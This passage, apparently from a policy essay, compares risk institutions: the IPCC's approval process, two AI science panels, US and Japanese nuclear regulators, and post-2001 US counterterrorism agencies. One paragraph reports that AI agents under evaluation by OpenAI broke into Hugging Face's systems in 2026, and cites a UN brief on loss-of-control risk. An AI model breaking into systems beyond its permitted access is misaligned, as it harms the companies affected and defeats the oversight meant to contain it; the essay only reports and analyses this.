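A government that has agreed to a summary word by word cannot easily dismiss it later. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 UN climate convention, told Agrawala that the panel had educated many officials and made them more ready to negotiate. Ripert had also chaired an IPCC committee, so this is partly praise from an insider, but attendance figures support it. The number of countries attending from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, rose from 14 at the first session in 1988 to 98 at the 1995 session.

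Governments sometimes catch problems during approval that reviewers or authors let through. A 1995 chapter on the costs of climate change valued a life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in poor ones. Governments refused to approve the working group's report that July, the first time this had happened.

The loss of boldness is real but easy to exaggerate. Oil exporters press for more emphasis on uncertainty and small island states for more on danger, and they often settle on the least that everyone can accept. A British diplomat recalled that the session at Sundsvall ended at four in the morning with delegates shouting at one another on the podium. IPCC conclusions are vaguer than those of the 1987 workshops, but easier to defend. Agrawala suggested letting a large majority approve summaries so that one or two governments could not hold up the rest, but the panel still works by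 consensus.

The panel's assessments have become less frequent. It completed them in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023, so the gap has grown from five years to nine. The seventh cycle began in July 2023, when governments elected the panel's new leaders, and should end in 2029, but governments have not agreed on a timetable. Many want all three working group reports ready for the 2028 "global stocktake", a formal check on progress under the Paris climate agreement. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) names India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal supporters of publishing the reports on impacts and emissions cuts afterwards. One argument for waiting, as Bomzan (2026) explains in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, is that the panel chose authors only in August 2025, so meeting the stocktake's deadlines would leave them less than three years for the work.

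In October 2026 the panel failed for the sixth session in a row to agree on a timetable for its seventh assessment (AR7). Its chair, Jim Skea, had said that publishing the whole assessment in 2028 would require a decision by the end of 2026. When the session resumed online in December, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable talks until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). A working group co-chair told a French newspaper that the work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

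### The review of 2010

The panel's 2007 report included the false claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. After the error became news in early 2010, the UN secretary-general and the panel's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the panel's procedures. The council published its review that August.

The reviewers judged the assessment process a success overall, but said that the part-time leadership and small secretariat had not kept up with the growing workload and public scrutiny. They found that readers of the draft had questioned the glacier claim and that the authors had not dealt with the comments properly. Agrawala had identified this weakness thirteen years earlier, when he wrote that the panel organised enormous reviews but left authors to decide how to respond. The panel had since appointed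 review editors to oversee the responses, and the council wanted them to use their authority.

The council also recommended an executive committee with some members from outside climate science, a full-time executive director, limiting the chair to one assessment, a conflict-of-interest policy and more consistent language about uncertainty. It wanted governments to send written comments before approval sessions, but it did not propose ending line-by-line approval. Over the next two years the panel created the committee, limited the chair to one term, and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors. But it filled the committee with its own office-holders and kept a secretary at the head of its staff instead of an executive director. Pachauri, who was already serving a second term, stayed on as chairman. These changes made errors easier to find and correct, but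 did not help a deadlocked panel decide faster.

### A risk institution without powers

The IPCC cannot test a technology, inspect a power station or order anyone to cut emissions. It does not direct research either. Bolin said the panel had deliberately avoided doing so because influence over grants would have made it more political. It has expert labour and information, very little money, and authority only in that governments accept its findings.

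That has been enough for the panel's own task. It has lasted 38 years, and its first report helped bring about a treaty within two years. The panel had no control over what governments then did about emissions, so it would be unfair to blame it for weak climate policy. It would also be wrong to expect a similar panel to control a danger just by describing it.

### Two panels for AI

People often compare two newer bodies to the IPCC. One is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit at Bletchley Park, in England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and Britain's AI safety institute provides the secretariat. About 100 experts contribute. Some 30 countries, and the UN, the European Union and the OECD, nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide the text.

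The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a United Nations body, created by a General Assembly resolution of 26 August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals. Bengio chairs this panel too, jointly with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's first report covered seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety, and appeared days before a UN conference on AI in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

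| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to create it | Mid-1987 | November 2023 | August 2025 |
| Who belongs | 195 states, with volunteer authors | About 100 experts, with government advisers | 40 experts |
| Who settles the text | Governments approve summaries line by line | The experts | The experts |
| First output | August 1990, after about 38 months | Interim report in May 2024, after 6 months | Preliminary report in July 2026, after 10 months |
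| Rhythm | A full assessment every 5 to 9 years | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with short updates between them | Annual reports and thematic briefs |

Both AI bodies gave up line-by-line approval, which accounts for much of their speed but also means that no government has committed itself to their conclusions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such panels decline when they lose either scientific credibility or political legitimacy. The AI bodies are too new to show whether they can earn political legitimacy without the IPCC's procedure. Leaving governments out of the drafting also may not produce blunter prose. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticizes the UN panel's definition of AI, a consensus of its 40 experts, for leaving out the people who build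 the systems. The criticism applies less to the report as a whole, which, as Salvaggio acknowledges, attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

The first problem with the comparison to climate is that AI changes faster. The UN panel's preliminary report estimated that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). If that continued through a six-year cycle like the IPCC's current one, complexity would double 10 to 18 times before the last report came out. Even with yearly reports, the tasks would become three to eight times more complex between editions. Bengio's team added two short updates in late 2025 for this reason.

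The UN panel has shown that it can move faster still, responding to an incident before an IPCC working group would have finished choosing its authors. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September the panel published a brief on the breach, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises. The panel found that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable agents. It released the brief unedited to have it ready for a gathering of world leaders.

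Access to evidence is the harder problem. Anyone with the right instruments can measure carbon dioxide in the air, and the IPCC can rely on published papers because they contain most of the important evidence about the climate. A few companies hold much of the evidence about frontier AI, including unreleased models, training methods, internal test results and the logs of incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Neither AI body can demand any of it, so even if they write faster, they may end up summarising what developers chose to publish. AI safety institutes, which have formed an international network, have somewhat better access because some developers let them test models before release.

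## Nuclear safety: regulators housed with the industry's promoters

Unlike the IPCC and the AI panels, nuclear regulators can send inspectors into a power station, demand test results and refuse a licence. But the first American regulators worked inside an agency that also promoted nuclear power, and until 2012 Japan's worked inside a ministry that did the same. Both countries eventually moved safety regulation to a separate body. The United States did so four years before its worst reactor accident, so its case can be used to check whether separation was enough.

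### One agency with three jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly, mainly for weapons. In 1954 it opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the AEC three jobs: making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), writing as historians at today's regulator, conclude in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that the three jobs were incompatible in a single agency.

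Many AEC officials worried more about too much regulation than too little. One commissioner, Willard Libby, warned in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" could stop the technology before it got started. The following year a group of power companies applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses, on the shore of Lake Erie. The AEC granted a construction permit despite the reservations of its panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

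*Book Review*, a LessWrong essay on Wellock's later history *Safe Enough?*, reports that the AEC's regulatory staff started with about 1% of the agency's budget and often had to ask the colleagues promoting nuclear power for technical advice. Between 1965 and 1970 the staff grew by half while its caseload grew sevenfold. Biber's argument would predict that safety work suffered, because it is easier to count reactor orders than prevented accidents.

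### The dispute over emergency cooling

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the used fuel is radioactive. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps must flood the core before the fuel melts. Engineers were confident that the containment buildings of early reactors would hold even a melted core. Then manufacturers began selling much larger reactors without enlarging the containment in proportion. The advisory committee pressed the AEC to study the problem, and in 1967 an AEC task force concluded that melted fuel might escape the containment. Safety now depended on emergency cooling, on which engineers had done few experiments.

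The AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s, but weak management, a design change and a shortage of money kept delaying it. The AEC made the shortage worse by moving money from safety research to the fast breeder, which its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called "a priority national goal". The regulatory staff and the outside advisers complained, but they did not control the research budget.

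In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant's path, and about 90% of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that real emergency cooling systems would fail, but the result surprised the researchers and cast doubt on the calculations behind those systems.

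The AEC withheld the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Seaborg was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder at the time, and power companies wanted licences faster. But Seaborg also asked the White House budget office for more safety money for the first time. Harold Price, the director of regulation, told a task force to produce a paper within a month, but the commission decided to issue interim rules before the group had finished its study. The rules limited the heat a reactor could generate, which forced some plants to run at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group founded two years earlier, called the rules vague, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts.

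Public hearings opened in January 1972 and lasted 135 days. Ford and Kendall (1974), two of the AEC's critics, noted that the board hearing the evidence was made up of AEC employees. The testimony showed that the AEC's experts disagreed about the interim rules, and the final rules, issued in December 1973, made small but important changes. Price's staff had taken the tests seriously, and in other cases they imposed requirements that the industry opposed. But their superiors, who were also responsible for building a breeder reactor, controlled the research money, the timetable and what the public heard.

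### A new agency with the old staff

Critics of the AEC had long wanted to separate regulation from promotion. Nixon wanted a separate agency too, but mainly because he hoped it would license plants faster after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and divided its work between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a research and development agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

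The NRC opened in January 1975 as a stand-alone agency with five commissioners. It could start work at once because it took over the AEC's regulatory staff, procedures and pending applications. Walker and Wellock consider the change a real improvement because officials responsible for developing reactors could no longer override safety judgments as easily.

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators did not realise the reactor was losing water and cut the flow to a trickle. About half the core melted as a result. The containment held and very little radioactivity escaped. Regulators had focused for years on the sudden failure of a large pipe and paid much less attention to small leaks that operators could make worse.

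President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician, to investigate. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC was "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not put safety first. One NRC commissioner thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The more specific findings included these:

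- The NRC called a problem "generic" if it affected several plants, and could then license each plant without solving it. In 1976 the outside advisers asked for more study of unlikely accidents before Three Mile Island's second reactor began commercial operation. The staff labelled the question generic, and the reactor got its licence two years later with the question still open.
- Operators at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had also interrupted emergency cooling during an incident in September 1977. An NRC inspector spent about five months trying to get colleagues to act on this, then went directly to two commissioners. They met a week before the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC's published account of the Ohio incident had described it as a valve malfunction and left out what the operators did.
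- The main inspector for the reactor that melted had completed an inspection shortly before the accident by reading the company's records and interviewing its staff, without examining any equipment.
- No office studied how operators and machines worked together. The NRC had considered requiring better instruments for diagnosing accidents as early as 1975, but the industry objected and the requirement was delayed.

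Some of this came from the AEC. Under the two-step licensing system of 1954, a company could start building before its design was complete. By the time of the full safety review, it had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, which made reviewers reluctant to order major changes. GAO, Congress's auditor, also blamed the new leadership. Its *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* called the NRC's first five years "complacent" because the commissioners had set no measurable goals and had not taken control of policy. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review of eight inquiries, found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

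The Kemeny Commission wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. In *Remarks Announcing Actions in Response to the Commission's Report*, Carter (1979) kept the commissioners but proposed giving the chairman the powers of a chief executive, and decided to appoint a new chairman from outside the agency. He also moved off-site emergency planning to another agency and told the NRC to speed up its plan to post a resident inspector at every site. The NRC tightened operator training, began studying small leaks and set up an office to analyse what went wrong at working plants. It issued no full-power licence until August 1980.

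Demand for new reactors had also collapsed, and companies stopped applying for construction permits after 1978. Over the next decade, the NRC's staff finished most of their pending licensing work and turned to plants already running. In Wilson's terms, the 1974 act changed the agency's legal duties at once, but its mission changed only when the staff's daily work did. The accident and the lack of orders probably did as much to change that mission as the separation from the industry's promoters had.

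### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), created in 2001, was a dedicated unit inside the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. AI testing offices in Britain and the United States are similarly housed in departments that promote the AI industry. In March 2011, a tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

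Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up a ten-member inquiry that held 900 hours of hearings. It found that the relationship between NISA and the plant's owner, TEPCO, amounted to "regulatory capture", according to NEI Magazine's *a manmade accident*. The inquiry's conclusions, reprinted in beSpacific's *Report*, attribute the disaster to collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. They trace the root causes to the organisations and the regulatory system rather than to the incompetence of individuals. The inquiry found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this but gave it no specific instructions. The inquiry also thought that precautions the NRC ordered after the attacks of September 11, 2001 might have prevented the accident, but NISA had not passed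 them on.

The Nuclear Safety Commission, which sat outside the ministry and checked NISA's reviews, did not get TEPCO to act either, so NISA's place in the ministry cannot be the whole explanation.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced both in September 2012. It has five commissioners, whom the prime minister appoints with the Diet's consent, and is attached to the environment ministry. Most of its first staff came from NISA, as the NRC's had come from the AEC, but the law restricted transfers back to the ministries that promote nuclear power. This was meant to keep officials' career prospects from influencing how they regulated the industry.

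The authority has acted against powerful companies. It issued stricter standards in July 2013, and the first reactor to pass them restarted only in August 2015. From 2021 until the end of 2023, it barred TEPCO from running the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures. In November 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, its first refusal under the new standards. That decision came nine years after the owner applied, partly because the owner had altered geological data. A review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body, judged in 2016 that the authority had shown independence and openness but needed more technical expertise and better inspection powers.

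Its independence has limits. In 2023 the government moved the rule on how long reactors may operate from a law the authority administers to one the economy ministry administers. The authority's commissioners voted four to one to accept the change.

### Can a safety regulator become too cautious?

People blame a regulator for an accident at a plant it approved, but hardly anyone blames it for a plant that was never built, or for the deaths from coal smoke that the plant would have prevented. Once the regulator is separated from the industry's promoters, nobody in the agency has the job of counting those losses. David Okrent, a former member of the NRC's outside advisory committee, thought that pursuing safety without regard to cost-effectiveness kills people.

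The cost of building nuclear plants did rise. The owners of Yankee Rowe, a small plant in Massachusetts, applied for a construction permit in 1956, had an operating licence by 1960 and spent about $39 million. Seabrook, in New Hampshire, took from 1973 to 1990 and cost more than $6 billion, over 20 times as much per unit of capacity before adjusting for inflation. The governor of Massachusetts caused part of Seabrook's delay by refusing to cooperate on evacuation plans.

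But regulation became slower and more expensive while the AEC was still promoting the industry. *Book Review* reports that the average wait for a construction permit grew from about a year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970, and that the AEC often ordered changes to plants already under construction. This happened partly because the AEC, in its early eagerness, had approved large new designs before anyone understood them. It then had to correct them at great expense while the public lost trust in it.

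In 2024 Congress told the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. President Trump went further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). He accused the NRC of guarding against "the most remote risks" while ignoring the costs of doing so. The order adds "facilitating nuclear power" to the NRC's mission, limits decisions on new reactors to 18 months, calls for staff cuts outside areas such as new licensing, and requires a complete revision of the rules. It also requires the NRC to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation does some harm, on the grounds that the assumption lacks a sound scientific basis. Walker and Wellock describe the evidence on low doses as unsettled, which is a better reason to study the question than to treat it as closed.

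The order's main statistic is also misleading. It compares 133 completed reactors authorised between 1954 and 1978 with the two authorised since then that have entered commercial operation. For many years after 1978, the NRC had no construction applications to approve or reject, and in the nine years from August 1980 it gave full-power licences to more than 40 reactors that companies had already started building.

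In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's commissioners, so the agency's basis in statute did not stop the president from changing who ran it. The order required the NRC to propose all the new rules within nine months, by February 2026, but the agency missed that deadline. It proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing only that summer (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*), and in September the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* described the agency as "nearly done" with its proposals.

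On 22 October 2026, the NRC completed its first major change to the reactor rules under Trump's order, a month before the deadline for finishing all of them. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), companies can now support a licence application with test results from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has demonstrated. The Energy Department inherited the AEC's promotional role, and in the order Trump told the NRC not to revisit risks that the department had already addressed. The final rule is stricter than that, because companies must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards, and the NRC makes its own judgment of safety.

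In November the NRC also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose warnings had led the AEC to study core meltdowns in the 1960s. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on new kinds of reactor and important safety questions, a change its chairman supports. It can still take up emerging problems, but it will do fewer ordinary licence reviews like the one during which it made its 1976 request about unlikely accidents at Three Mile Island.

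## Terrorism: the FBI and CIA before 2001, and the Department of Homeland Security after

The FBI and the CIA had followed al-Qaeda for years before it killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on September 11, 2001. Each agency had an office that worked only on al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden. After the attacks, Congress combined 22 existing agencies into a new Department of Homeland Security. How the FBI and CIA acted before the attacks is among the best evidence that existing agencies neglect new dangers, but the department's record provides little evidence that new agencies do better.

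### What happened to 340 recommendations

Zegart (2007), a political scientist, examined in *Spying Blind* whether American intelligence agencies had adapted to terrorism after the Soviet Union fell. To avoid judging the agencies with hindsight, she collected the twelve major unclassified studies of American intelligence and counterterrorism from 1991 to 2001. Six came from bipartisan commissions, and one was the FBI's own strategic plan. The twelve studies made 514 recommendations, 340 of them about the intelligence agencies. Zegart then traced what had become of each of those 340 by September 11, 2001.

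| Outcome | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully carried out | 35 | 10% |
| Partly carried out | 30 | 9% |
| Carried out to an unknown extent | 7 | 2% |
| No action | 268 | 79% |

Some of the 35 successful recommendations were only for further study of a problem. The most common complaint in the reports was poor coordination, the subject of 94 recommendations. The director of central intelligence was supposed to coordinate more than a dozen agencies but controlled less than a fifth of the intelligence budget. The defense secretary controlled the rest. In December 1998 the director, George Tenet, declared war on bin Laden in a memo and said he wanted no people or money spared. He then failed to get the large increase he sought for the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, and on September 11, 2001, the center had five analysts assigned to bin Laden.

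Zegart acknowledges that governments sometimes appoint commissions to put off a decision, and that some of the proposals look unwise today. A 10% success rate is also hard to interpret without a figure for commissions on other subjects. The agencies could not have carried out many of the recommendations alone. For example, only Congress could have given someone else control of the Pentagon's intelligence money. The 268 failures therefore do not measure resistance inside the agencies, which Zegart considers only one cause, along with the self-interest of politicians and career officials and the fragmented structure of the federal government.

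The case of Khalid al-Mihdhar, an al-Qaeda member, shows more clearly how an agency's habits mattered. In January 2000 the CIA watched him and other members meet in Malaysia. It learned his full name and passport number, and that he had a multiple-entry US visa. Nobody put him on the State Department's watch list, which would have kept him out of the country. During the Cold War the CIA had had little need to keep foreign terrorists out, so it had no formal training or settled procedure for listing them. One employee told congressional investigators that it was "not incumbent" even on the bin Laden unit to do so. By the time the CIA listed al-Mihdhar, on 23 August 2001, he was already in the country and had taken flying lessons. On 11 September he helped hijack the aircraft that hit the Pentagon.

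The bin Laden unit had its own staff and a single task, as ARPA did. But it depended on the rest of the CIA for people, and on other agencies to act on what it found.

### What earned an FBI agent promotion

The FBI declared terrorism its top priority in 1998. According to Zegart, 6% of its personnel were working on counterterrorism on September 11, 2001, and new agents got more vacation time than counterterrorism training. A few weeks before the attacks, an internal review gave all 56 FBI field offices failing grades for counterterrorism.

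The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that in 2000 the FBI still had twice as many agents on drug cases as on counterterrorism. According to Wilson, FBI executives once did not want money for drug cases either. The bureau had evidently come to accept that work, perhaps because drug cases at least produce arrests.

The commission said this was because the bureau judged performance by numbers of arrests, indictments and convictions. An agent could spend years on a terrorism investigation without producing any of these, so the work did little for a career. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict the same. The head of the FBI could announce a new priority in a day, but agents still had reason to pursue the cases that would get them promoted.

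The bureau's culture also suited criminal cases better than intelligence work. One official told Zegart that "real men don't type" and that an agent needed only a notebook, a pen and a gun. The FBI's computers could not search its case files for the words "flight training school". In July 2001 an agent in Phoenix wrote a memo warning that bin Laden might be sending terrorists to American flight schools, but it never reached the top of the FBI or any other intelligence agency.

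### Critics, and the FBI after 2001

Some readers accused Zegart of relying on hindsight. Zegart (2007) replied in *9/11* that all 340 recommendations predated the attacks, so people at the time could see what needed to change. This answers the charge as it applies to the need for reform, but it does not show that carrying out the recommendations would have stopped the plot.

Paul Pillar, who spent nearly three decades at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council, argues that bureaucratic resistance to change is a myth and that the agencies get too little credit for adapting on their own, according to *In Defense of Irrelevance*, a review in the CIA's journal. There is some support for his view. The CIA opened its Counterterrorist Center in 1986 and its bin Laden unit in 1996, and a count of outsiders' recommendations can miss changes like these. But Pillar was a senior official in the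 Counterterrorist Center in the late 1990s, so he is defending his own colleagues' work.

Pillar also argues that intelligence has less influence on policy than Americans suppose. Presidents Clinton and Bush both received repeated warnings about al-Qaeda, and the 9/11 Commission concluded that policymakers understood bin Laden was dangerous. Better agencies would not have helped much if policymakers had still decided to do little. But this argument does not explain the failures involving the watch list and the Phoenix memo, because that information never reached policymakers.

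After the attacks, the FBI shifted toward counterterrorism. Robert Mueller, who had become director a week before the attacks, moved more than 500 agents from criminal work to counterterrorism in 2002, most of them from drug cases. The bureau increased the number of joint terrorism task forces, in which agents work with local police, from 35 to more than 100, and roughly doubled its number of intelligence analysts within about five years. The 9/11 Commission considered proposing a separate domestic intelligence agency, like Britain's MI5, but decided against it, partly because creating one would distract the officials responsible for counterterrorism while the threat was still high.

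Zegart was pessimistic at first. The Wilson Quarterly's *Intelligence Tests* quotes the book's conclusion that even the attacks were not enough "to jolt U.S. intelligence agencies out of their Cold War past". In 2011 Zegart credited the reforms with some major successes, including the killing of bin Laden that year, but thought other reforms had failed or merely added red tape. A review commission that reported to Congress in 2015 found that the FBI had improved, though its intelligence work still lagged behind its law enforcement. The FBI's experience shows that an existing agency can take on a new mission, but the FBI did so only after a catastrophe, with a new director, more money and a president who asked about terrorism every morning.

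### Twenty-two agencies under one head

President Bush first responded by creating a coordinating office in the White House, which Tom Ridge, a former governor of Pennsylvania, began to run in October 2001. Ridge soon decided the office was too weak and proposed merging three border agencies, but found no support for the idea in the administration. Democrats in the Senate wanted a larger department, built mainly around border security. The White House opposed them until the spring of 2002, then decided to design a bigger merger of its own.

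Light's *The Homeland Security Hash* describes how five White House aides designed the Department of Homeland Security in secret within weeks. One of them chose a nuclear weapons laboratory to move into the department by phoning a friend and asking which would fit, though the laboratory was never moved. Secrecy kept the agencies from defending their turf, but it also kept out people who understood their work. The aides forgot to include a chief intelligence officer or a policy planning staff, and the department got neither until 2005.

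Bush announced the plan for the department on 6 June 2002 and signed the act creating it that November. The department opened in March 2003, eighteen months after the attacks, with about 180,000 employees. The agencies merged into it brought 22 personnel offices and 19 financial systems. Congress did not reorganize its committees to match, and in one year the department's officials had to testify before 70 committees and subcommittees.

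Congress also expected the merger to need no extra money or staff. Officials were supposed to fight terrorism with savings from cutting duplication, while continuing existing work such as rescuing boaters and running flood insurance. Four years later, only 65% of the department's budget went to programmes that Light counts as homeland security. For most of the 22 agencies, the merger amounted to an added mandate and a new department head.

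Dara Cohen, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Barry Weingast argue in *Crisis Bureaucracy* (2006) that this was partly intentional. They give two reasons why Bush gave up his opposition to a department and then proposed one far larger than anyone else's. He did not want to lose a major fight in Congress, and a large merger served domestic aims unrelated to terrorism. If an agency that enforces environmental or safety rules must also guard against terrorists on the same budget, it has to take people and money from its older duties. The president could thus weaken regulation he disliked without asking Congress to repeal it. They think this came at the expense of homeland security, because reorganising so many agencies disrupted their work.

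The mechanism is more convincing than the motive, since a new duty without new money would squeeze the old ones whatever the president intended. Light's account of hurried aides who barely knew the agencies they were moving suggests improvisation at least as much as a plan. *The Creation of the Department of Homeland Security* emphasises other political aims, namely winning the 2002 elections and weakening federal employees' unions. A paper from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, traces the department to the older struggle between presidents and Congress. In its account, Bush wanted an office free of congressional interference, then learned that such an office could not get much done. All these motives may have played a part.

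One part of the department, the Transportation Security Administration, was a new organisation. Congress created it in November 2001, before the merger, to take over passenger screening from the airlines' contractors. It had a statute, its own money, a single task and a one-year deadline. It hired more than 50,000 people and met the deadline, although the cost of its main recruitment contract grew from about $100 million to more than $700 million. This speed did not guarantee good screening. In 2015 news organisations reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons or explosives past its screeners in 67 of 70 tests.

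### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) is the most prominent agency that the merger may have harmed. Before 2003 it was independent, and its director could speak directly to the president. The magazine *Government Executive* rated it among the best-managed agencies in Washington shortly before the merger. When the White House proposed the department, the Heritage Foundation's *The President's Proposal to Create a Department of Homeland Security* warned that FEMA must still be able to help communities after floods and fires.

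In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans and killed more than 1,300 people. FEMA's help came late. Light links the delay to the merger, citing three years of cuts to the natural disaster budget to free money for antiterrorism, the loss of dozens of senior executives, and the loss of direct access to the White House. In a reorganisation just before the storm, the department had also taken away FEMA's responsibility for preparedness, and with it useful connections to state officials.

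Others put more of the blame on FEMA's leaders and the size of the disaster. The agency's head, Michael Brown, had come from an association of horse breeders and had little experience with emergencies. FEMA had also performed badly after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was still independent, and recovered under an experienced director. A Senate inquiry concluded in 2006 that FEMA had never been ready for a catastrophe on Katrina's scale. It recommended replacing FEMA with a stronger agency inside the department instead of making FEMA independent again.

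The Coast Guard joined the department on the same day as FEMA and rescued more than 33,000 people after Katrina. The merger law required the department to keep the Coast Guard and its older missions intact, and the commandant reported directly to the secretary. FEMA had no such protection. The comparison is imperfect, since flying helicopters to rooftops is easier to organise than supplying a flooded city, but it suggests that the terms on which an agency joined mattered more than the merger itself.

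Congress gave FEMA similar protection in October 2006 and restored its preparedness duties and its access to the president. These provisions did not protect its workforce. Government Executive (2026) reports that GAO found more than 4,300 people, about 17% of FEMA's staff, left in the 2025 financial year. The department had encouraged departures and dismissed some newer employees without assessing the effect on disaster response.

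### Radiation portals and air samplers

The Domestic Nuclear Detection Office is a closer test of whether a new organization helps with a rare catastrophic risk. President Bush created it by directive in April 2005 as a dedicated unit inside the new department. Its director reported to the secretary, agencies with nuclear expertise lent it much of its staff, and Congress established it in law in 2006. It therefore had most of the features that had helped ARPA.

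The office's largest project was a new machine for screening cargo at ports. The existing portals detected radiation but could not identify its source, so harmless goods such as cat litter and ceramics set them off. An officer then had to inspect the container with a handheld device. The new portals measured the energy of gamma rays, which differs between radioactive materials, and were meant to distinguish uranium for a bomb from ceramics. In July 2006, fifteen months after it opened, the office awarded contracts worth up to $1.2 billion.

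GAO reported that October that the office had based its case for buying the new portals on the assumption that they would correctly identify highly enriched uranium 95% of the time, but that the three competing models had done so only 70% to 88% of the time in tests in Nevada in 2005. When a harmless radioactive material masked the uranium, the best model identified it about half the time and the worst 17% of the time. Each new portal would cost about $377,000, compared with about $55,000 for an old one.

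The next round of tests gave weaker evidence. GAO found that the office had let the manufacturers practise on the materials it would use in the formal tests and adjust their machines. Later, better tests showed that the new machines had an advantage when the nuclear material was thinly shielded, but hardly any with thicker shielding, which a competent smuggler would presumably use. Congress had forbidden full-scale purchases until the secretary certified a significant improvement, and that certification never came. The department cancelled the programme in 2011, after spending more than $280 million.

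The office was responsible for developing the machines, testing them and making the case for buying them, so it had reason to want good results. The Atomic Energy Commission had faced a similar conflict of interest over reactors. The office also consulted too little with the customs officers who would use its equipment. They could have explained at the start that another of its projects, an X-ray machine for finding shielded nuclear material, was too large for the inspection lanes at the ports. The old portals lasted longer than expected. By 2016 the country had nearly 1,400 of them, and they scanned almost all arriving cargo containers.

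BioWatch, the department's system for detecting biological attacks, had a similar history. It began in 2003 and places air samplers in more than 30 cities. Workers collect the filters by hand and take them to laboratories, so a result can arrive 12 to 36 hours after a germ is released. The department planned an automatic version that would give results within about six hours, at an estimated lifetime cost of $5.8 billion, but cancelled it in 2014. GAO concluded the next year that the department could not say how large an attack the existing samplers would detect, because it had never set technical requirements for them.

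Existing agencies might have done no better, because shielded uranium is physically hard to detect and there are hardly any real attacks to judge a detector by. But being new did not make up for either office's weak testing. GAO and Congress, which had no stake in the portals, saved more money than anyone in the department did.

### The office that closed in 2026

In December 2017 the department formed the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office by merging its nuclear office with most of its health office, which ran BioWatch. Officials planned to apply the nuclear office's methods to chemical and biological threats, according to Defense Daily's *New CWMD Office Will Integrate Chem-Bio Needs Into DNDO Business Model*. GAO later found low morale and unanswered questions about whether the programmes worked. Committee leaders from both parties feared that the office "may be struggling with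 its mission", according to HSToday's *Bipartisan Bicameral Homeland Security Committee Leaders Press DHS on Reported Changes*.

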